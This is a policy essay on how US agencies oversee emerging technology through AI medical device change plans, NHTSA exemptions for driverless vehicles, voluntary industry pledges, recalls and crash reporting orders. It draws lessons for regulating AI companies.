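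Performance standards for automated driving are still some way off. The press release *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes a three-year, $5 million NHTSA project to gather data for the first ones, which the agency hopes will lead to a single national standard. NHTSA is also updating its technical guidance for the first time since 2017, and companies have begun carrying paying passengers without drivers since that version came out. The update will cover topics such as remote assistance and how a driverless car should behave after a crash.

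### Approving future changes to AI devices

A developer of AI medical software may want to retrain it every few months, and a new FDA application for each significant change would take too long. A December 2022 law therefore allows a company to submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without applying again.

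In December 2024, the FDA issued guidance on what such a plan should contain for AI software. The company should list the changes it intends to make, describe how it will develop and test each one, state which results would make it abandon a change, and assess the risks. Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from two more makes of scanner, provided the new version misses no more strokes than the old one on a fixed set of test scans. The company could release the retrained version as soon as it passed. It would have to go back to the FDA to offer the software for children, because the plan did not mention them.

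The FDA's advice on how to write a plan is guidance, so a company may propose something different. Once authorised, the plan is binding because it is part of the FDA's permission to sell the device. A company that makes a significant change outside the plan, or skips the tests the plan requires, loses the legal exemption from applying again. It is then selling an unauthorised device, and the FDA can seize the product or go to court. A significant change to the plan itself generally needs a new application.

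Checking is the weaker part because the company runs the tests itself and the FDA does not review the results before an update reaches patients, though its inspectors can examine the records later. The 2022 law lets the FDA require, as part of a plan, that the company notify the agency if the device stops working as intended.

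## Exemptions and waivers: permission with conditions

The FDA can hold a device maker to its change plan because the company needs the agency's permission to sell. NHTSA is rarely in that position. According to its *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), none of its standards covers how well software drives, so a company doesn't need the agency's approval to add an automated driving system to a car that meets the existing standards. Waymo built its robotaxi service this way, with cars that kept their steering wheels. But several old standards assume a human driver and require a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. A company can't put a vehicle without that equipment into commercial service until NHTSA exempts it, and the agency can attach conditions.

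### How a car exemption works

Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations sets out the procedure. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* describes four grounds for an exemption, and a manufacturer applies on one or more of them. A company that made fewer than 10,000 vehicles in its most recent year can argue that compliance would cause it substantial economic hardship. Any manufacturer can ask for an exemption to develop or field-test a new safety feature or a low-emission vehicle, or argue that the standards prevent it from selling a vehicle that is, overall, at least as safe as a compliant one. In every case, NHTSA must also find that the exemption would serve the public interest and the aims of the safety statute.

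Except in hardship cases, a company may build no more than 2,500 exempt vehicles in any 12 months, for at most two years. Hardship exemptions can last three years. The time limit applies to production, so a vehicle built in the last week can stay on the road for as long as it works, under the same conditions. To keep building, the manufacturer has to apply again through the same process. If it files a complete application at least 60 days before the exemption expires, the exemption continues while the application is pending.

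NHTSA has to announce each application, take comments and publish its reasons for granting or refusing it, so the process resembles notice-and-comment rulemaking for a single firm. The agency may set any terms it considers appropriate. It can change or end the exemption if it finds that the company misled it or that the exemption no longer serves the public interest, and any interested person can petition for such a change.

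### Google, Nuro and General Motors

Google first tried to avoid needing an exemption. In November 2015 it asked NHTSA to interpret the existing standards so that a car with no steering wheel or pedals would satisfy them. NHTSA replied on 4 February 2016 that if nobody in the car can drive it, the "driver" in the standards can mean the software. But the agency could not interpret a standard that required a foot-operated brake to allow a car without one. For problems like this, Google would need an exemption or a rule change, and NHTSA considered rulemaking "ill-suited" as a first response. In 2017 Google's project, by then renamed Waymo, retired its small purpose-built prototype and continued with minivans that already met the standards.

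Nuro, a Californian start-up, applied for an exemption for its R2X, an electric delivery vehicle with a top speed of 25 miles per hour and no room for a person. Nuro wanted to leave out mirrors and a windscreen of approved glass, and to exceed the limit on how long the reversing camera's picture may stay on. It argued that these requirements did nothing for safety in a vehicle with nobody inside.

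NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) shows how narrow the test of equal safety can be. The agency compared the exempt R2X with a version that had the mirrors and windscreen. Both would use the same driving software, so NHTSA held that the software's ability was irrelevant to the comparison. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that a mirror requirement assumes a driver who looks in the mirror and reacts, and that Nuro should have to show its software would do as well. This is a strong objection to the policy, because the vehicles would go into traffic without any federal finding that they could drive, but it is weaker as a reading of the law, because a compliant R2X with identical software could have gone on the road without an exemption. NHTSA left open whether it would consider driving ability if a future vehicle needed many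 more exemptions.

Instead, the agency used conditions on the exemption to oversee the vehicles' driving. Nuro had to report every crash within 24 hours and follow up within seven days with detailed data. If the software had been in control, Nuro also had to show what the sensors had detected in the 30 seconds before the crash. Every 90 days it had to report its mileage, major software changes, breaches of traffic law and every time a remote operator took over. It had to keep ownership of the vehicles and be able to halt the whole fleet. After a cybersecurity incident that might affect safety, it had to stop operating and could not resume without NHTSA's approval. These conditions applied for the life of the vehicles, and a breach could end the exemption.

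A carmakers' association had argued that safety self-assessments made such reports unnecessary, but NHTSA would not rely on the self-assessments because they were voluntary.

General Motors applied twice for exemptions and never got a decision. In January 2018 it asked to run a Chevrolet Bolt without human controls, hoping for approval by the end of 2019. NHTSA spent 15 months on the petition before it asked for public comments, according to Just Auto's *Cruise to seek US regulatory approval for hands free driving*. GM withdrew the petition in 2020 and applied again in 2022 for the Origin, a purpose-built robotaxi that needed exemptions from parts of six standards. Shepardson (2024) reported that NHTSA had still not acted when GM put the Origin on hold in July 2024, partly to avoid an "uncertain path to regulatory compliance". Cruise, GM's self-driving unit, had also lost its driverless permit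 in California after one of its robotaxis struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet in October 2023.

| Applicant | Applied | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM (Bolt) | January 2018 | GM withdrew in 2020 | No decision |
| Nuro (R2X) | 23 October 2018 | Granted 11 February 2020 | 476 days |
| Ford | July 2021 | Ford withdrew | No decision |
| GM (Origin) | 2022 | GM shelved the vehicle in July 2024 | No decision after two years |
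| Zoox | 22 August 2025 | Granted 31 July 2026 | 343 days |

By January 2025 NHTSA had received fewer than five such requests for automated vehicles and had granted only Nuro's. That decision took 476 days, longer than Cato's 401-day median for a major federal rule, though the two periods start at different points. The exemption seems to have saved little or no time, even though it covered only one slow vehicle with nobody in it.

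### Zoox and the quicker process

In an open letter of 13 June 2025, NHTSA (2025) gave two main reasons for the delays. It had tried to write one set of conditions for a vehicle's whole life, although the software would keep changing, and it repeatedly had to ask applicants for more information. It promised clearer instructions, more flexible conditions and decisions on most applications "within months rather than years".

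Zoox, which Amazon owns, was the first big test. Its robotaxi has two rows of inward-facing seats, no steering wheel and a top speed of 75 miles per hour. The company applied for exemptions from parts of eight standards, covering everything from windscreen wipers to brakes. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), NHTSA opened a 30-day comment period on 11 March 2026, more than six months after Zoox applied. NHTSA (2026) then granted the exemption from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. The process took 343 days, just under a year, so it barely counts as "months". But the agency had become faster, considering that Zoox's request was much broader than Nuro's and involved passengers.

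NHTSA now sets the conditions in two parts. The published grant contains a permanent condition that puts the vehicles under continuing oversight. The details go into an "operational authorization", which NHTSA can replace by letter as the software improves or a problem appears. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that fixed terms can become too strict or too lax because a service may start small, slow and local and later become quite different.

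Under its exemption, Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where its vehicles operate, keep its remote operators in the United States and not sell the vehicles to the public, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, said the agency could "pull the exemption" if it saw major safety issues. He was confident that the vehicle's systems outperformed the requirements the agency had waived, but said NHTSA still wanted to make sure the driving software worked properly. The agency had treated Nuro similarly, granting an exemption for the hardware and then monitoring how the vehicles drove.

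Alongside the Zoox decision, NHTSA published interim guidance for applicants and asked for comments on it. It also announced an interim final rule that lets its administrator extend an exemption to vehicles a company built before the grant. Zoox already had 105 vehicles. Robomart, which wants to run a low-speed driverless vehicle, is waiting for NHTSA to evaluate its application.

### Changing the standards instead

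Companies will need fewer exemptions if NHTSA amends the standards themselves. In March 2026 it proposed that vehicles without manual controls should no longer need a gear display, windscreen wipers or defrosters. It followed with proposals on tyre labels in April and brakes in June. These proposals cover three of the eight standards in Zoox's exemption. NHTSA says it plans to update four more, which leaves only the standard on window glass. It expects that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once the updates are complete.

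There is little point in requiring wipers in a vehicle without a driver, but NHTSA uses the exemption to impose conditions. A company whose vehicle met the amended standards would not have to publish maps or accept an operational authorization, although it would still have to report crashes under a separate order. Tesla has begun building its Cybercab, which has no human controls, without explaining how it will get approval. It could wait for the amended standards.

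NHTSA had proposed a partial answer on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Its AV STEP programme would have been open to any company running automated vehicles, whether or not it needed an exemption. An applicant would have had an independent body assess its safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The company would then have sent NHTSA regular reports, many of which the agency would have published. The programme's voluntary design implied that companies that didn't need an exemption could decline to join, but NHTSA hoped they would join to reassure insurers, city authorities and business partners.

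NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA cited its own reassessment, the public comments and progress on other projects. Two days earlier, the United States had voted for a United Nations regulation on automated driving whose draft also required manufacturers to submit a safety case. The vote does not bind American companies unless NHTSA writes its own rule.

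To replace exemption conditions, NHTSA would need a binding standard for the driving itself, which it started work on in March 2026. That July, the federal regulatory agenda listed an advance notice on assessing automated driving, a step before a proposed rule, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. If the old equipment requirements disappear well before then, NHTSA will have less control over new driverless vehicles than it has over Zoox now.

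### Drones: thousands of exemptions before a rule

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went through a similar sequence on a much larger scale. Aviation rules assumed a pilot on board and even required certain documents to be in the aircraft, which made little sense for a camera drone. In 2012 Congress let the FAA approve particular drone operations before it had a general rule. The agency granted its first exemptions to six film and television companies in September 2014, and had granted more than 5,000 by the time its small-drone rule took effect in August 2016.

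The exemptions influenced that rule less than one might expect from their number. When the FAA published its proposal in February 2015, it had granted a few dozen exemptions at most, and the proposal already contained the main requirements of a 55-pound weight limit, flight within the operator's sight and a written test for operators. The rule dropped the requirement for a conventional pilot's licence, which exemption holders had generally needed. Most exemptions came after the proposal, as the FAA began approving new requests that closely resembled ones it had already granted. They allowed businesses to fly while waiting for the rule.

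The clearer case of learning came later, with night flights by drones. The 2016 rule banned them but allowed the FAA to waive the ban for operators who explained how they would fly safely. The agency granted thousands of these waivers, and in January 2021 it made night flying legal for any operator with the right training and lights, citing the safety record under the waivers. They tested the change the agency was considering and produced evidence on many operators doing much the same thing, which two car companies with quite different vehicles cannot provide.

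Rules for flights beyond the operator's sight, which long-distance delivery and pipeline inspection need, have taken longer. An advisory committee recommended a rule in March 2022. In May 2024 Congress told the FAA to propose one within four months, but the agency took almost 15. The August 2025 proposal would replace most case-by-case approvals with permits and certificates, and make the operating company, not an individual pilot, responsible for safety. The rule was not final at the end of 2025, and Congress had given the FAA until December 2026, 16 months after the proposal, to finish it.

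### Spaceflight and sandboxes

Congress took the opposite approach to private human spaceflight. Since 2004 it has barred the FAA from writing most rules to protect the people on board, so that companies could gain experience first. The ban was to last eight years, but Congress has extended it repeatedly, most recently to 1 January 2028. The FAA still licenses launches to protect people on the ground. Companies must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and must get their written consent. These duties are enforceable, but they don't make the flight safer. Because the ban applies to the whole industry, the FAA has no passenger safety rule to waive in return for better testing.

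The FAA did issue waivers for test flights, and one of them shows the risk of waiving a safety requirement. In October 2014 the experimental spacecraft SpaceShipTwo broke up over California after its co-pilot unlocked the tail mechanism too early. The co-pilot was killed. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the FAA had earlier waived its requirement to analyse hazards from human and software error. The company had not asked for the waiver, and the FAA had granted it without establishing whether the company's other precautions would protect against a single human mistake.

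Regulatory sandboxes are a more organised version of the exemption. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known one in 2016. A firm tests a new financial product on a limited number of real customers for a limited time, under supervision and sometimes with particular rules waived. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, economists writing for the Bank for International Settlements, found in 2020 that firms entering this sandbox raised about 15 percent more capital over the next two years and were about 50 percent more likely to raise any. That is evidence that investors value a regulator's attention, but it does not show whether customers came to less harm, which a safety agency would need to know before copying the idea.

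Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill in September 2025 that would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers of federal rules under a similar arrangement. Few federal rules are written for AI models, so a waiver would often be of little use to a developer.

### Who sets the conditions

When an agency does have something to waive, much of the bargaining happens in private. Under its interim guidance, NHTSA will discuss conditions with the applicant before granting an exemption, aiming for terms that put safety first without "unduly burdening the applicant". The public can suggest terms during the comment period, but it sees a redacted application and no draft of the conditions. NHTSA publishes the first operational authorization with the grant. It can then change the authorization, at the company's request or on its own initiative, without another round of comments, although it publishes each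 new version.

Exemptions for research and demonstration are even less public. NHTSA decides them by letter after exchanges with the company, and between 2016 and 2025 it used them for more than 460 imported automated vehicles. In April 2025 it opened the scheme to vehicles built in the United States, and Zoox soon received an exemption. Zoox had declared in 2022 that its robotaxi met the federal standards, and NHTSA had opened an investigation into that claim. Just Auto reported that the 2025 exemption effectively closed the investigation, on terms that included removing or covering any claim that the vehicles fully complied.

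A company may disclose more about its software to officials in private talks than it would in a public file, and NHTSA can tighten terms by letter in days if a robotaxi starts blocking fire engines. But a sympathetic administrator can loosen them just as fast. The conditions are legally enforceable, and Nuro's were far more demanding than anything in NHTSA's voluntary guidance, though they apply only to the few companies whose vehicles break an old rule. Breaking one is a poor guide to how dangerous a vehicle is. A robotaxi with a steering wheel that nobody uses can carry passengers through the same streets without meeting any of these conditions.

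## Voluntary industry agreements: what they delivered in cars and chemicals

NHTSA could set conditions for Nuro and Zoox because their vehicles did not meet existing rules. An agency with no existing rule to waive can threaten to write a new one, and firms may promise to act in the hope of avoiding it. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) presents an economic model in which a threat of legislation induces polluters to sign an agreement. Roughly, a firm joins when joining costs it less than the threatened rule's cost multiplied by the chance that the rule is adopted.

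### What a threat is worth

Suppose a government is considering a pollution tax that would cost each of ten chemical firms $10 million. The firms think the tax has a 50 percent chance of passing, so the expected cost to each is $5 million. The government would drop the tax if the firms voluntarily cut pollution to the level it wants, which would cost them $24 million in total. If all ten join and split the cost equally, each pays $2.4 million instead of an expected $5 million.

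If the chance of the tax is only 20 percent, its expected cost falls to $2 million per firm, or $20 million for all ten, so they will not pay $24 million to avoid it. They might still offer a smaller cut that costs $10 million, if the government would accept it.

Even with the stronger threat, each firm would like the others to pay. If one firm leaves, the other nine pay about $2.7 million each, which is still worth it to them, and the firm that left avoids the tax without paying anything. More firms can leave in the same way until five remain, each paying $4.8 million. If one of those five left, the other four would have to pay $6 million each and would abandon the agreement, so all five stay. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, showed more generally that some firms still have a reason to join even though others free ride.

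The government gets its pollution cut, but half the industry contributes nothing, and the agreement is fragile. If the chance of the tax falls to 45 percent, the tax's expected cost to each firm is $4.5 million, and the five contributing firms will stop paying $4.8 million each unless a sixth joins them.

### The emergency braking pledge

In September 2015 NHTSA and IIHS, the insurers' research institute, announced that ten carmakers had agreed to make automatic emergency braking standard. Four months later Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen petitioned NHTSA to require it by rule. In March 2016 the number of carmakers in the agreement rose to 20. Mark Rosekind, who then ran NHTSA, said agreements could be three to four years faster than rules. IIHS (2016) gave the official estimate for braking as three years, and expected the pledge to prevent 28,000 crashes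 and 12,000 injuries in that time.

The carmakers promised to fit the system to virtually all vehicles up to 8,500 pounds in the production year starting in September 2022, and to heavier ones up to 10,000 pounds three years later. In practice, "virtually all" meant 95 percent. Each company had to file a yearly progress report in a public docket, and IIHS and NHTSA published the results.

The petitioners objected that nobody could enforce the pledge and that its tests were too easy. Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Advocates Demand Federal Agency Act on Auto Safety Petition* (2016) called the pledge a "backroom deal". NHTSA refused the petition on 18 January 2017, two days before a new administration took office. It argued in the Federal Register (2017) that a rule often takes six to ten years to reach full effect, and that the pledge and the published safety ratings would together bring "substantially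 similar" benefits sooner. The pledge therefore helped the carmakers avoid a rule, as the model predicts.

They also kept the promise, though some left it very late.

| Production year ending in August | Carmakers at 95 percent | New that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 | Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla, Volvo |
| 2020 | 10 | BMW, Hyundai, Mazda, Subaru, Toyota, Volkswagen |
| 2021 | 12 | Ford, Honda |
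| 2022 | 15 | Mitsubishi, Nissan, Stellantis |
| 2023 | 20 | General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Kia, Maserati, Porsche |

Stellantis finished fitting the system to its heavier vehicles in the year to August 2026. IIHS points out that the pledge set no separate target for that class, so a carmaker could have left many of its big pickups without the system and still reached 95 percent overall.

The pledge demanded far less of the brakes than the 2024 federal standard does.

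| | 2016 pledge | 2024 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid contact at up to 50 mph, or 62 mph if the driver brakes too weakly |
| Pedestrians | Nothing | Avoid contact in tests by day and in the dark |
| Vehicles covered | 95 percent of each signatory's | All, from every manufacturer |

A car that approached the test target at 25 mph and hit it at 15 mph would have satisfied the pledge, but it would still have had 36 percent of its original kinetic energy at impact, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

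### How much the braking pledge changed

Some carmakers would have fitted automatic braking without any pledge. The first four to reach the target were Tesla and three premium brands. The Consumer Federation of America's *Automatic Emergency Braking, A Technological Vaccine* (2017) complained that the early progress mainly benefited luxury buyers. NHTSA had also listed the technology in its car ratings, and IIHS was rating it.

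The pledge probably mattered most for the slower companies. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) reported that five of the 20 carmakers still fitted automatic emergency braking to less than half of their vehicles in 2020. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) reported that Stellantis went from 43 percent to more than 95 percent in a single year. Ratings alone seldom produce such a jump. When NHTSA relied on its ratings to spread stability control and reversing cameras, only about 70 percent of vehicles had them, whereas about 90 percent of vehicles made in 2022 had automatic braking.

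That gap of 20 percentage points is a rough estimate of the pledge's effect, and probably too high. Congress ordered a braking rule in November 2021, just as the slowest carmakers were catching up, so they may have been responding to the law as well as to their own deadline.

The claim that the pledge was faster than a rule has held up well. NHTSA agreed in October 2015 to write a braking rule for heavy lorries, which no pledge covered, but did not publish a proposal until July 2023. A car rule started in 2016 might have moved just as slowly. But the pledge covered only low-speed braking, and by 2024 NHTSA no longer thought its benefits were similar to those of a rule, because most deaths happen at higher speeds. The pledge also did not cover pedestrians, about three-quarters of whose deaths happen in the dark.

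Since then the carmakers have resisted the stricter standard and cited the pledge in their defence. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), which announced the lawsuit over the rule, cited the voluntary commitment as background. NHTSA had already made small corrections to the rule in response to the industry's petitions, clarifying the warning signals and fixing a mistake in one pedestrian test. The new administration's freeze on regulations then delayed those corrections (NHTSA, 2025).

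NHTSA justified the two-year delay it proposed in November 2026 by citing early tests of 2025 models, in which automatic braking systems did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. The difficulty is real, and a system that brakes hard for no reason is also dangerous. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the lobby group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and "particularly confounding" while the same department was speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking. On NHTSA's 2024 estimate of 362 lives saved per model year, a two-year delay would lead to about 700 more deaths, or fewer if many carmakers meet the standard early.

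### Responsible Care

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's best-known pledge, had no numerical target. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 by requiring every member to adopt the Responsible Care code.

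The code contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for cutting pollution. A firm could satisfy the requirement for continuing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had never done so. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The nuclear power industry's equivalent body was tougher. It twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

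*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the code reduced pollution. It used data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, drawing on the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which US factories report their releases of listed chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

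The firms that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox found no evidence that members then improved faster than non-members, and in one of their models members improved more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

If dirty firms join the code because they find pollution hard to cut, their slow progress may reflect who joined rather than what the code did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the two. A company joins as a whole, so pressure at one plant can bring in all its others. If New Jersey officials press Dow Chemical over a local plant, for example, Dow has more reason to join, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Pollution at such plants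 gives a fairer test of the code's effect.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed 2,735 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. When they compared similar plants and corrected for the choice to join, they found that members of the voluntary programme did no better than non-members, even though members had cut their pollution per employee by 11.8 percent a year during the 1990s, against 2.6 percent for non-members. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9 percent, more than the average plant cut in a year.

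The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants, which may not always be true. The register also measures routine releases, while the accident that prompted the code was a sudden leak. Responsible Care may have made such accidents less likely, but they are too rare for these studies to show whether it did.

The association's spokesman, Terry Yosie, responded to the findings by saying it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The disappointing results therefore apply to the earlier version, which had no outside checks.

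### The 33/50 programme

In February 1991, under its 33/50 programme, the EPA asked companies to help cut releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. These were national goals, and each company chose its own contribution. The EPA called the programme "enforcement neutral": it promised participants no relief from inspections and threatened no extra scrutiny for firms that stayed out (Innes and Sam, 2008). By March 1994 it had invited more than 8,000 companies, and nearly 1,200 had joined, according to *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* in Resources.

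National releases and transfers had fallen by 40 percent by 1992 and by 50.7 percent by 1994, beating both goals, the second a year early. But the EPA measured from 1988, more than two years before it launched the programme. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994) found that 40 percent of the reductions came before the programme existed, and that companies outside it reported 26 percent of the reductions.

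Those two shares may overlap, since some of the early cuts came from companies that never joined. Participants acting after the launch therefore made between 34 and 60 percent of the reduction. The 1988 total was nearly 1.5 billion pounds, so a 40 percent fall was about 600 million pounds, and participants cut roughly 200 to 360 million of that during the programme. The programme itself caused at most that much, because several companies already had plans to reduce emissions, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Majors Join Voluntary Emissions Cuts Project*.

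The EPA's best evidence for the programme was that releases of its 17 chemicals fell nearly twice as fast after 1991 as those of others on the register, according to an agency report reproduced by the mapping website MapCruzin. In 1999 the economists Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon also credited the programme with a significant fall in releases by chemical firms. But the 17 included two solvents that damage the ozone layer, which the Clean Air Act was already phasing out. In 2006 the economist Gamper-Rabindran excluded both solvents, corrected for which firms chose to join, and found no reduction from the programme in several major industries. The programme may have sped up some cuts, but the EPA's figure greatly exaggerates its effect.

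### The nanomaterials scheme

In January 2008 the EPA launched a voluntary scheme to collect information on nanoscale materials, whose particles are so small that they can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. Companies had begun selling these materials, but manufacturers often had no duty to notify the agency because it did not treat a nanoscale version of an existing chemical as a new one. The scheme asked companies to submit what they already knew about their materials and invited them to help produce new safety data in a second stage.

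By December 2008, 29 companies and trade associations had reported on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to take part in the second stage. In an interim report the following month, the EPA estimated that companies had not reported about 90 percent of the nanoscale materials likely to be on the market. Many of the reports it received lacked data on hazards or exposure. The agency concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily.

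The EPA proposed a compulsory reporting rule in 2015 and issued it in January 2017, nine years after the voluntary scheme began. Existing manufacturers had to report once, by August 2018, and anyone planning a new nanoscale material must generally notify the agency 135 days before making it. The rule requires only information that a company has or can reasonably obtain, not new tests.

### Conditions that made a difference

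| Pledge | Target and date | Who reported results | Coverage | Rule behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 95 percent of each carmaker's light vehicles by August 2023 | IIHS, NHTSA and Consumer Reports, naming each carmaker | Over 99 percent of the market | Petition in 2016, order from Congress in 2021 |
| Responsible Care | None | Each firm, to its own association | Most of the industry's output, but about a third of plants | General fear of stricter laws |
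| 33/50 | National cut of 50 percent by 1995; firms set their own | EPA, from a public register | About 15 percent of firms invited | None tied to the programme |
| Nanomaterials | Reports within months, but no required number | EPA | About 10 percent of materials | Reporting rule, issued nine years later |

A measurable target with a date lets outsiders see who is behind. Many of the safety promises AI companies have made lack such a target, so a firm can claim progress whatever it does. Under the braking pledge, the results also went to organisations with their own reasons to publish them. IIHS belongs to the insurance industry, which pays for crashes, and Consumer Reports sells its judgement to car buyers. Each yearly report named the carmakers that had reached the target, so an industry average could not conceal a company that had fallen behind.

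Near-complete coverage mattered because it left almost no companies to free-ride on the others. It was easier to achieve with 20 carmakers than with thousands of chemical companies, however the pledge was worded. Unlike the chemical schemes, the braking pledge also covered a technology that buyers value and that was already on sale. With only four cases, and all of these conditions present in the one success, we can't tell which condition matters most.

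The threat of a rule is the hardest condition to maintain, because a successful pledge weakens it. When NHTSA announced the braking agreement in March 2016, it said it was continuing its regulatory work. Ten months later it cited the agreement as a reason not to start a rule, and the threat returned only when Congress acted in 2021. An agency could avoid this by continuing to draft the rule while the firms carry out their promise. The carmakers have now met their last target, but no federal rule stops them from removing automatic braking from their cheapest models until the federal standard takes effect in 2029 or 2031.

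## Acting after the fact: recalls, reporting orders and broken-promise cases

Carmakers may not sell a car whose automatic braking stops it suddenly on an empty motorway, though they may still leave automatic braking out. No rule on braking software forbids such sales, but the 1966 US safety statute requires manufacturers to recall any vehicle with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, whichever part is to blame. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a similarly broad ban on deceiving consumers. Neither law mentions AI, so they don't go out of date when the technology changes.

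### How recalls reach software

NHTSA's investigations usually start with drivers' complaints or crash reports. The agency opens a preliminary evaluation, in which it can demand a company's documents and data, and moves to a fuller engineering analysis if the evidence warrants it. It may then ask for a recall. If the company refuses, NHTSA has to hold a public meeting, order the recall and, if challenged, prove the defect in court. Few companies let a dispute over their cars' safety go that far, so most cases end in a negotiated repair, and judges rarely rule on what the law required.

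In September 2016 NHTSA issued an enforcement bulletin on how it would apply this power to driving software (NHTSA, 2016). Under the bulletin, a software hazard counted as a defect once engineers knew its cause, even if nothing had failed yet. A system could also be defective if it did not allow for drivers who predictably stop paying attention. Manufacturers had to keep looking for such risks after sale. The bulletin was guidance and gave only the agency's "current views", but the statute behind it is binding.

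A recall can cover software that works as its maker intended. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which needs a supervising driver despite its name, had a setting that let the car roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. In early 2022, after meeting NHTSA officials, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to remove the setting. The defect was Tesla's decision to let the cars break a traffic law, and the company fixed it with an over-the-air update.

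### The crash reporting order

NHTSA can't investigate crashes it doesn't know about. Its older reporting rules asked manufacturers for quarterly figures and covered deaths only when somebody had alleged a defect, and the reports did not show whether a car had automated driving. But the safety statute lets the agency "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports". NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) used that power to make companies report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, or driver assistance that steers and controls speed under a human's supervision.

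NHTSA issued the order without a proposed rule or a round of comments. It served the order on 108 companies on 29 June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Federal agencies also need clearance from the White House budget office before they can demand paperwork. NHTSA (2021) reports that it requested emergency clearance the day it served the order and received a six-month clearance the next day.

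A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the system handed control back to the driver one second before impact. NHTSA has amended the order three times.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | June 2021 | Serious crashes reported within one day, with an update after ten |
| First amendment | August 2021 | None of substance |
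| Second amendment | May 2023 | Five days for less serious crashes; new definition of "engaged" |
| Third amendment | June 2025 | Five days for serious crashes too; fewer minor crashes; no more monthly reports of "nothing to report" |

The second amendment also responded to industry concerns and put in writing some practices NHTSA already expected, according to Walters and Watkins's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (2023). The third removed more reporting requirements. Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a car was towed. For automated vehicles, they can leave out some minor crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage.

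NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, filed in May 2026, defends the longer deadline. Companies had complained that a one-day limit meant keeping staff on call at weekends, while the agency often didn't follow up until several days later. Companies also tend to contact NHTSA directly after a bad crash. The agency expects about 9,574 reports and updates a year, each taking two hours, and estimates the industry's total labour cost at about $2.4 million, under 1 percent of the braking rule's estimated yearly cost.

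The order does well on the four questions. It binds each company it names, 106 of them in May 2026, and they cannot withdraw. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* carries the same daily penalties as the statute's other record-keeping duties. However, a new company has no duty under the order until NHTSA serves it with a copy, and the agency can loosen the terms as quickly as it wrote them. The order also lasts only three years at a time, and its paperwork clearance has to be renewed as well.

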